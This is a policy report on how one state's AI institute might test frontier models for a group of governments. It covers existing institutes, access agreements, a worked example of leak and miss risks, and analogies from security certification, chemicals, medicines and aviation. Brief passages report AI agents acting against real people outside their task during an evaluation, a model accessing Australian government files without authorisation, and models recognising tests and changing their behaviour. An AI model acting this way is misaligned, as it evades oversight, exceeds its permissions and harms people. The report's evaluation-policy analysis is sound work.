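# Single Points of Contact for Evaluating Frontier AI Models Across States: Trust, Classified Information and Developers' Choice of Jurisdiction

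## Who tests frontier models for governments

A single point of contact for evaluating frontier AI models is an arrangement in which one state's institute gets access to the models from their developers, tests them and reports to a group of governments that agree to use its findings. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. No official scheme goes by this name. The idea draws on proposals, existing institutions and the way other fields handle tests across borders. It responds to a situation in which few governments can test the most capable models before release and developers hesitate to open those models to every state that asks.

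The bodies that now test frontier models for governments are new, and the oldest, the British one, dates from November 2023. They are usually called "AI safety institutes", although the British and American ones have dropped "safety" from their names.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

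The evaluator first needs tasks, such as those in DualChem, a recent set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Experts chose the questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because a procedure that yields a useful material may also yield a harmful one. Scale keeps the data out of circulation, because a model that has seen the questions during training can score well without having the skill, but this secrecy also leaves outsiders with less to check.

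Evaluators also need access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests, because the public version may refuse a question it could answer and so hide its real capability. Developers frequently give US evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Such a version would be more dangerous than the public one if it leaked, so developers have a reason to be selective about who receives it.

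Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full capability. A model that fails a hacking task on a single prompt may succeed with a command line, a search tool and twenty attempts. A success is therefore much stronger evidence about a model's capability than a failure, which shows only that this evaluator did not bring the capability out with the methods it used.

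Scoring is mechanical for multiple-choice questions but harder for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, gave the example of a scorer who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight and so can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

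Governments still have to judge what test results mean, and two competent governments could judge the same result differently. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and found that they answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67%. Models that recognised a question as possibly dangerous still answered it most of the time. These are Scale's own figures, and even if accurate they do not show whether a novice with one of these models could make a weapon.

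The British institute combines several kinds of test for this reason. *Our First Year*, by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes automated sets of hundreds of questions for a quick assessment, red-teaming, in which specialists in a particular threat probe the model by hand, and human uplift studies. An uplift study resembles a clinical trial. Representative users, for example novices, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and the researchers measure whether the model helped them. *Our First Year* also stresses that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. Another government that received the results would get evidence about particular dangers, but no pass-or-fail verdict that it could adopt.

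### Why governments want to test before release

The plainest reason to test models before release is that developers can still fix the weaknesses found. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, described working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before systems are widely used. After release, everyone who has the model also has its weaknesses. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its internal parameters, the developer may have no way to take it back. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

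Early testing also gives governments time to prepare. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It had shared the model with 50 organisations, which were using it to find and patch flaws in their own software, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. With the same notice, a government could find and patch flaws in the software used by its hospitals and power grid.

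The Commons committee pointed out that most frontier models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Nearly every other government is in the same position. Such a government cannot regulate how those firms build a model, but it can try to learn what the model does before its citizens start using it.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* closes with the arguments that compulsory tests would slow American developers relative to foreign rivals and that large firms might use them to hold back open-source competitors. These are objections to compulsion more than to testing, and so far neither Britain nor the United States has made tests compulsory.

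### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. In its first year it evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that worked with it. Its test suites cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

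Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the laboratories. The Commons committee reached the same view in November 2026, writing that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The committee put the lack of statutory powers for model access second in a list of ten gaps in British AI safety law and practice.

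In spring 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already called in *Safety first?* for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach, which it judged was failing to give proper assurance that systems were safe. The government later promised Parliament that it would place AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But one stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, which is well short of a right to demand their models. In August 2026 Britain still had not announced mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, although Narayan had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

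In practice AISI does get models to test, but its access is not secure. Narayan confirmed in October 2026 that its scientists were testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A month earlier, reports said the White House had asked two American developers to hold new models back from British testers.

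### The American centre and its agreements

The American counterpart, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov describes the order in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

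According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST also calls it industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The phrase is close to this report's subject, but it refers only to companies' contact with the US government.

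In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. NIST announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of named developers to five. NIST also said then that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

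NIST gave some detail of what the agreements of 2026 allow:

- CAISI may evaluate models before the public can use them, assess them again afterwards and conduct other research with the developer.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. Many of them give feedback through a task force called TRAINS, whose member agencies include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.
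- Testing may take place in classified environments.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the agreements' detailed terms. A foreign government therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether CAISI may share a result abroad. The article also stresses that companies did not have to sign.

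An executive order of June 2026, examined in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), left the system voluntary but moved part of it to a small group of national-security bodies, which builds a classified test of cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models qualify. A state that wants American findings on hacking may therefore have to deal with an intelligence agency instead of a standards body.

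According to the Associated Press, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The reports rest on unnamed sources and do not show that anyone has changed a result.

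### The other institutes and the international network

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had a mandate to evaluate frontier models from the start, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024. The EU's AI Act also gives it legal powers over developers that the British and American bodies lack. Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes by spring 2024. The Canadian institute had partnered with the British one by May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

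On 21 November 2024, these bodies and their counterparts from Australia, Britain, France, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Not all ten members had an institute in the British sense, so the network's founding text, its *Mission Statement* (2024), also covers "government mandated offices". The members described themselves as technical organisations. They undertook to act in line with their existing mandates, so joining gave none of them a new power to obtain a model.

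They chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The passage on testing matters most for a single point of contact. Members planned to build common best practices, and said this work "may include" joint testing exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what is appropriate. The network has since run joint tests, but members did not promise in the *Mission Statement* to accept one another's findings or act on them, so a member that receives a worrying result from a partner is free to repeat the test or ignore the result.

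Some pairs of countries have closer ties. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing capabilities "interoperable", and by November they had carried out several joint exercises, Ilott and Leung reported. Even then, the two institutes tested alongside each other rather than one testing on behalf of the other.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members as at the launch and describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on helping partners develop practical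 ways of testing. The role does not give Britain a commission to test on other members' behalf or a right of access to any developer's models.

Most governments are outside the network. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to narrow that gap. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes' work to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. The proposal concerns what to measure and how, and would not give a government outside the network anyone to test a particular model for it before release. The founding members offered such governments only information and technical tools, "where appropriate".

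## What a single point of contact would do, and the case for one

A government that has nobody to test a model can build its own institute, go without findings, or rely on another country's institute. A single point of contact is a way to organise that reliance. The host state is the country whose institute tests the model, and the receiving states are the governments that use its findings instead of running the full test themselves.

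### Three functions

The host state first negotiates with each developer over which version of a model its evaluators will see, how long before release they will see it, and what they may do with it. It then decides which dangers to test for and runs the tests. Finally, it reports to the receiving states in enough detail for them to act, for example by warning hospitals about a new kind of attack or keeping the model out of government offices.

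A state can get early access to a model, test it or share findings with other governments without doing the other two. An institute can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, but only after the model is public. It can also obtain a model early, test it thoroughly and tell no foreign government what it found. A state with no evaluators could still collect other countries' findings and pass them on. A strong testing record therefore does not by itself make a state a suitable host, because its developers' contracts or its own secrecy laws may stop it from reporting.

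A single point of contact combines two earlier ideas, mutual recognition of evaluations and regional institutes. The closest early statement of it is *Safer together*, an article that The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wrote for the OECD's AI policy site in 2024. The article lists mutual recognition, under which states accept one another's results without repeating the test, among the possible benefits of the network. A model tested by one country's institute would gain credibility with all the members. The article also mentions "regional AISIs", which could give groups of countries a voice without each founding an institute, and cites the European Union's membership as a model. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop where participants had raised the idea of regional institutes a few months earlier.

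### How it differs from similar arrangements

MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes the American centre as the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. The centre is a point of contact for only one country, serving the departments of its government. A host state would play roughly the same role for a group of governments.

In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that by November 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and had led an exercise across the network with Singapore. Every participant in such a test needs its own evaluators and, if the developer has not released the model, access to it. With a host, the receiving states would not need either.

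A treaty agency would answer to its member states collectively. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear facilities for decades under agreements with governments. A host institute stays part of one government, whose ministers set its budget and can change its priorities, but other states could start using it without negotiating a treaty.

Private evaluators also test frontier models. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, names two: METR in Berkeley, which specialises in testing whether models can replicate on their own, and Apollo Research in London, which studies deceptive behaviour. Either could sell or give its findings to a foreign ministry. But no government is accountable for their work, and they are unlikely to have the secret national-security information that she lists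 as an advantage of government institutes.

### Four premises and their objections

The first argument for a single host is that qualified staff are scarce. In late 2024 the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most had budgets of around $10 million a year, though the British institute had about $65 million. Low government pay makes hiring harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but ten governments competing for the same specialists might mostly hire them from one another.

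A receiving state that relies on a host and never tests a model itself will have few people who can judge the host's report, and fewer who could take over if the reports stopped. *Safer together* favours specialisation between institutes but warns that overreliance on a partner could be very damaging if political shifts or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation. Governments are still founding institutes in any case. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all done so since the network's launch, according to CEPA. Different dangers also call for different specialists. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA he doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

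Another concern is repeated testing. CSIS argues that the costs are often prohibitive for a company that must show its product is safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions, and that institutes can save time and money by dividing up the work. Microsoft, which develops AI models and would gain from fewer tests, helped pay for the CSIS paper. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though not to reject it. The costs come largely from the use of ten different measures, so if ten institutes agreed on one method, much of the saving would follow even if all ten kept testing.

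Some duplication is also worthwhile. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplication so well that nobody checks a result or tries another method. She adds that a strategy may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Both dangers are greater in a young field like this one.

The argument about secrecy is that sensitive material is more likely to leak when more people hold it. An evaluator may hold a model with its safeguards removed, the developer's trade secrets, and methods that criminals could also use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Participants at a May meeting of about 40 experts, summarised in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, said that evaluators now need more access than they get through the ordinary interface customers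 use to send a model questions. Models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so evaluators may need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal states.

But how much each holder could leak depends on the method of access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran with the British institute and Anthropic. They put Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. Each side had to approve the computations. The test ran in under two hours, and the institute never held the model. Anthropic could see the code that fed in the questions, but not the secret questions. The partners would still have to scale the method up for the largest models. If they managed it, a tenth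 tester would add much less risk than it does when every tester receives its own copy of the model or a powerful login.

The last premise is that the dangers cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that a model from OpenAI, an American company, had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Australia had a clear interest in knowing what that model could do before anyone used it. But Dennis, Clare and colleagues caution in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024) that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that some AI issues do not need it. Their criteria, as Thurnherr summarises them, include harm that spills over borders and uneven capacity to govern. Testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking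 meets both criteria. Whether a model gives sound legal advice in a particular country is much more a matter for that country.

A receiving state gives up some authority even when all states face the same danger. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) treats the level of acceptable risk as a question of values that is best left outside the network. A host could respect this by reporting measurements and leaving each government to decide what to do about them. But the host would still choose what to test, and a country whose water system runs on unusual software may find that the host never tried to break into anything like it. There is also political opposition. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered his country as an "honest broker" and called for a single set of global principles and standards. Donald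 Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. A host that only measures models would be much weaker than worldwide regulation, but it would still need access to American models.

A sole host may also have to pause its testing or may lose access to models. In August 2026 the British institute, AISI, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most evaluation work only around the end of September, after restricting the agents' internet access and monitoring the runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any government that relied on AISI alone would have had no new findings from those tests in the meantime. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI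 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that by late September Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. When access returned in October, the British AI minister said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

### A worked example

Suppose ten governments each want to test the models of the same six developers. That takes 6 × 10 = 60 direct arrangements. If one of the ten acts as host, it needs six arrangements with developers and nine with receiving states, or 15 in all.

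Suppose also that each institute holding a model has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. If ten institutes hold the model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% if only one does.

Now suppose the model has a dangerous ability, and any one tester fails to find it 20% of the time. Two independent testers would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The receiving states benefit from the second tester only if both report to them. If ten institutes test separately and share nothing, each government still has a 20% chance of missing the danger, however many of the others have found it.

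| Arrangement | Direct arrangements | Chance of a leak | Chance that a given government does not learn of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 15 | 2% | 20% |
| Two hosts that pool their findings | 21 | about 4% | 4% |
| Ten separate testers that share nothing | 60 | about 18% | 20% |

The 21 arrangements in the middle row consist of twelve with developers, one between the hosts and eight with receiving states. The last two columns cannot be compared directly, even though two hosts look much better than one on these made-up numbers. The chance of a leak applies to every model, while the chance of a miss applies only to models that have the dangerous ability. If one model in ten has it, a single host misses it in 2% of all models and a pair of hosts in 0.4%. The second host therefore prevents a miss in 1.6% of models and adds a leak in almost 2%. Whether the added leaks are worse than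 the prevented misses depends on what leaks and what the testers would have missed.

Independence matters at least as much. Two institutes that use the same question sets and the same elicitation will tend to miss the same things. If the first misses 20% of the dangers and the second fails to find 80% of those, both miss 16% (0.2 × 0.8), so adding the second institute reduces the share missed by only four percentage points. Thurnherr's worry about monoculture applies here, because a second opinion is worth less the more closely the institutes align their methods.

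The leak figures probably understate the risk of using a single host. An institute that holds everybody's models is a more attractive target than one of ten, so its own chance of a leak may be well above 2%, though concentration would be the riskier choice on this measure only if that chance exceeded 18%. The figures also count only institutions that hold the model. If the host sends its full report to nine governments, the report can leak from any of ten institutions.

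The count of 60 also favours the single host, because it assumes that all ten governments could get access if they tried. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA. For most governments, then, the realistic alternative to a host's report is no pre-release test. Without a test they would miss the danger every time, so a host that misses it 20% of the time would be a large improvement.

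### Proposals for the network and for an agency

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed dividing the network into three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute and strong cybersecurity. They would vote and have access to everything the network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just starting, would join working groups and see selected material but could not vote. Observers, such as companies, universities and other governments, would advise on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent British and American representatives and one to three others in rotation.

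Adan and colleagues considered giving the whole network access to models before release, but advised against it for now. They reasoned that the material was too sensitive to share even among all the core members, that developers would probably prefer to deal with institutes one by one, and that the network had no way to put pressure on a company. They thought developers had shared models with Britain and the United States largely because the companies operated there. A single host removes the first problem, since only one institute holds the model, but not the other two. The paper notes that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared, and a host with no important developer in its territory has little leverage over them.

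Still, the same authors support much of the reasoning behind a host. They want institutes to share some results so that all can be well informed "even if only some of them have access to models for testing". They also suggest many countries could take part through regional institutes, because it might be wasteful for each country to set up its own.

CSIS put more weight on contribution. Its paper recommended that members give the larger tasks to those best able to carry them out, which for the time being meant the United States, Britain and Singapore, and that a country's influence grow with the money and expertise it puts in. New members might first have to show a minimum of expertise. That would keep the network small and capable but exclude the governments that most need tests run by others. CSIS would reach those governments through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD. A host financed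 and directed by its strongest members would also face a problem that *Safer together* identifies in its comparison of possible secretariats. A permanent seat in one country brings continuity, but other members may think that country's own priorities come first. An international organisation would look more neutral but would probably work more slowly, and developers might find it harder to give it their models.

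For Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, cooperation between institutes is an early stage of something larger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models and find out whether governments and companies value the results.
2. They build secure ways to share information and test together, and may specialise, with one working on biological dangers, for instance, and another on how models work inside.
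3. Governments use the regular AI summits to turn shared practice into agreed safeguards.
4. A monitoring system compares what companies do with what they promised, at first from published documents and later with technical checks on their computers.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

The final phase is an International AI Agency that sets standards, monitors compliance and spreads the benefits of the technology. A single point of contact would fit into the second phase, although the specialisation Belfield describes would produce several hosts, one for each subject. Having several hosts might be the better design, since it would conserve scarce expertise without making every government depend on one institute for everything. However, governments would lose the second opinion within each subject.

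Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with the IAEA. Some critics say that states do not agree about the danger, and he replies that the leading states already see a threat to national security and that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. Others say that software cannot be inspected like uranium, and he points out that training a frontier model takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed. His scheme depends most on the second answer, which he concedes would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power or in scattered locations. That answer also applies more to training than to testing. An inspector who counts chips can learn that a company is building a large model, but still needs an evaluator to learn what the model can do.

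Chips would also be the incentive to join, since under a companion agreement members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not meet the agency's safeguards. A host has only its findings to offer or withhold. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, and expected the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

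States have not created such an agency. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyber-attacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a register of serious incidents. Those tasks do not include testing new models for governments, so somebody else would have to do that even if states created the body.

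## How governments accept one another's tests in other fields

Governments have relied for decades on foreign tests of chemicals, medicines, aircraft and computer security products. In these fields, "mutual recognition" covers several practices that require very different things of the state that vouches for the test.

### Four degrees of acceptance

Suppose a host state tests a new model and finds that it breaks into a typical company network in three out of ten attempts. A receiving state could use that finding in four ways.

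| Degree of acceptance | What the receiving state does | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reads the result and decides freely whether to act or test for itself | Permission to share, and a candid summary |
| Shortened testing | Skips the tests the host has already run and does the rest | The exact version of the model, and a list of what the host did and did not test |
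| Shared data | Accepts the three-in-ten figure without repeating the test, then judges the risk itself | Full results from an agreed method, and a testing process open to inspection |
| Shared verdict | Adopts the host's conclusion, for example that the model is safe enough for government offices | Criteria for acceptable risk that both states share, and a warning if the conclusion changes |

The members of the international network of institutes have committed only to the first degree. Shortened testing helps only states that have their own evaluators. A state that receives shared data can do without evaluators, but it still needs people who can judge what a success rate of 30% means for its hospitals. A shared verdict would suit a government with no experts, but that government could not tell when the host was wrong.

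A state that wants to judge for itself needs to see more of the host's material than a state that adopts the host's conclusion. If the host must keep its data secret, it can offer only a summary or a verdict, and accepting a verdict without data requires the most trust.

### Certificates for computer security products

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, smart cards and encryption software. A developer first sets out what its product protects and against which threats, or adopts a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one class of product. It then hires an accredited laboratory to study the design and test the product. A certification body in the state concerned checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The assurance level, on a scale from 1 to 7, shows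 how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is.

Some member states of the Common Criteria scheme issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) counted 36 members in August 2025, after Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus had joined that summer as accepting states. Its most recent count of issuing states is 18, from March 2023, so about half the members rely entirely on the others. Total membership may have risen since August 2025, because the programme of the scheme's annual conference, ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*, scheduled further signatures for 29 September 2026.

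States can start or stop issuing certificates. Poland joined as an accepting state in December 2018 and became an issuer a little over four years later. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, gave up issuing in 2021 because the role no longer matched the effort it was putting in. Britain stopped in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and that British buyers and developers showed little demand for certificates. Britain still accepts certificates from elsewhere. Governments that had relied on British certificates could turn to more than a dozen other issuers, but they would have had no alternative if Britain had been the only one.

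Before a state may issue certificates that others recognise, experts from existing issuers observe its certification body at work on real evaluations, a procedure called shadow certification. Peers then assess the body's competence and procedures about every five years, so the other members do not have to check each certificate.

Members do not recognise every certificate in full. Their agreement of 2000 allowed recognition up to assurance level 4 without a shared specification, but after fourteen years of experience they replaced it with a narrower one. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by the German federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), recognition now extends to level 2, plus the developer's procedures for fixing flaws. It can go further if the laboratory worked strictly to a "collaborative" protection profile, one that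 governments, laboratories and industry have written together. Under a separate agreement, SOG-IS, a smaller group of European states recognised smart-card evaluations up to the highest level, having worked out detailed methods for that technology together.

The arrangement also has an exception for national security. A member may decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with its own law, in particular if the product is to protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a ministry could accept a foreign-certified firewall for its public website and reject the same firewall for its secret network. The arrangement is not binding under national or international law, so nobody could take a member to court for refusing a certificate, even without the exception.

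Since June 2019 the members have moved certificates to an archive after five years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns buyers not to judge a product's risk by its certificate alone, but to consider the seller's reputation and country of origin as well. Members therefore share a verdict only on whether a product meets its stated requirements at a stated depth of examination, and each government decides for itself whether to trust the product in a particular place.

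### Chemicals: shared data and separate judgements

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Before selling a new pesticide, a company must show regulators how it affects health and the environment. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* puts the cost of testing one new active ingredient at about €21.5 million. Without the system, a company might have to repeat many of these tests for each country where it wanted to sell the pesticide.

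Every OECD member state, and every outside state in the OECD's system for accepting test data, must accept a study's data if the study meets three conditions. The laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, which are rules on how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work. A national monitoring programme must have inspected the laboratory, and that programme must have passed an OECD evaluation. The duty to accept the data is legal, since an OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the organisation's council adopted it. The duty covers only products within the scope of the national monitoring programme, as the OECD notes in its guidance on outside states.

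Under the OECD system, inspectors from other countries visit each national programme every ten years. Companies can report a country that rejects a valid study, and can use a password-protected site to describe differences in how countries apply the rules. A working party of officials evaluates the comments and suggests what to do. The Common Criteria members check their issuers similarly, but the OECD system also gives companies a regular way to complain about the states that are supposed to accept results.

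Governments must accept the data "for assessment purposes", but each may still set its own level of environmental protection. Two regulators can therefore accept the same laboratory study of a pesticide's effect on fish and reach opposite decisions, perhaps because farmland in one country drains into a salmon river.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry a net €309 million a year. A more recent OECD page, *Chemical safety and biosafety*, puts the figure for Mutual Acceptance of Data at about €410 million. The 2019 estimate assumes, based on industry surveys, that without the programme a second country would reject 30% to 35% of the first country's data. Almost 99% of the gross savings came from tests that companies did not have to repeat. Common formats for regulators' pesticide assessment reports saved only about €2.2 million. A government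 still needs nearly two person-years to review the data on one new active ingredient, so a state without toxicologists gains much less from the system than a state with them.

An outside state must first accept other countries' data while they remain free to reject its own monitoring, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It becomes a full participant once its programme has satisfied them. Seven outside states have become full participants: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

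### Medicines: a foreign approval as a shortcut

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has used foreign approvals under its International Recognition Procedure since January 2024. Its list of trusted regulators covers Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. If one of them has approved a drug, the company can apply in Britain with the same evidence and the foreign regulator's assessment reports. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days if the approval is recent and the case is simple, and within 110 days if the case is harder.

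The product must be the same one the foreign regulator approved. The MHRA makes a targeted assessment, issues its own licence and may refuse if it finds the evidence too weak. Of the four degrees, this is shortened testing, and it relies heavily on the foreign regulator's verdict.

Two details would be useful to a group of governments that wanted an AI host. Britain drew up its list alone and did not need the listed states to accept British approvals in return. The company itself gives the MHRA the foreign assessment, so much of the material arrives without one government having to disclose a company's secrets to another. A developer could share an institute's report on its model in the same way, if the institute allowed it.

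### The Boeing 737 MAX: when regulators took their judgement back

In aviation, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries usually validate that certificate with limited checks of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month.

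The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on the signal from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. That same day, the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding in its review. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after most other large aviation authorities had done so.

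The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know it. An investigation by the US House transport committee also criticised the FAA for delegating certification work to Boeing employees. The foreign regulators had accepted the FAA's certification of a system that the FAA did not fully understand.

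EASA then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself instead of leaving them to the FAA, and it would review the design more broadly. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA about ten weeks later, but China did not clear it until December 2021. Canada and EASA let pilots silence a distracting stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not allowed.

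These regulators kept using Boeing's data and cooperating with the FAA, but stopped adopting the FAA's conclusions. They could do this because they still employed engineers and test pilots and had the legal power to ban the aircraft from their airspace. A government that relied entirely on the FAA's technical judgement could have grounded the aircraft in March 2019, but would have had no way to decide when to let it fly again.

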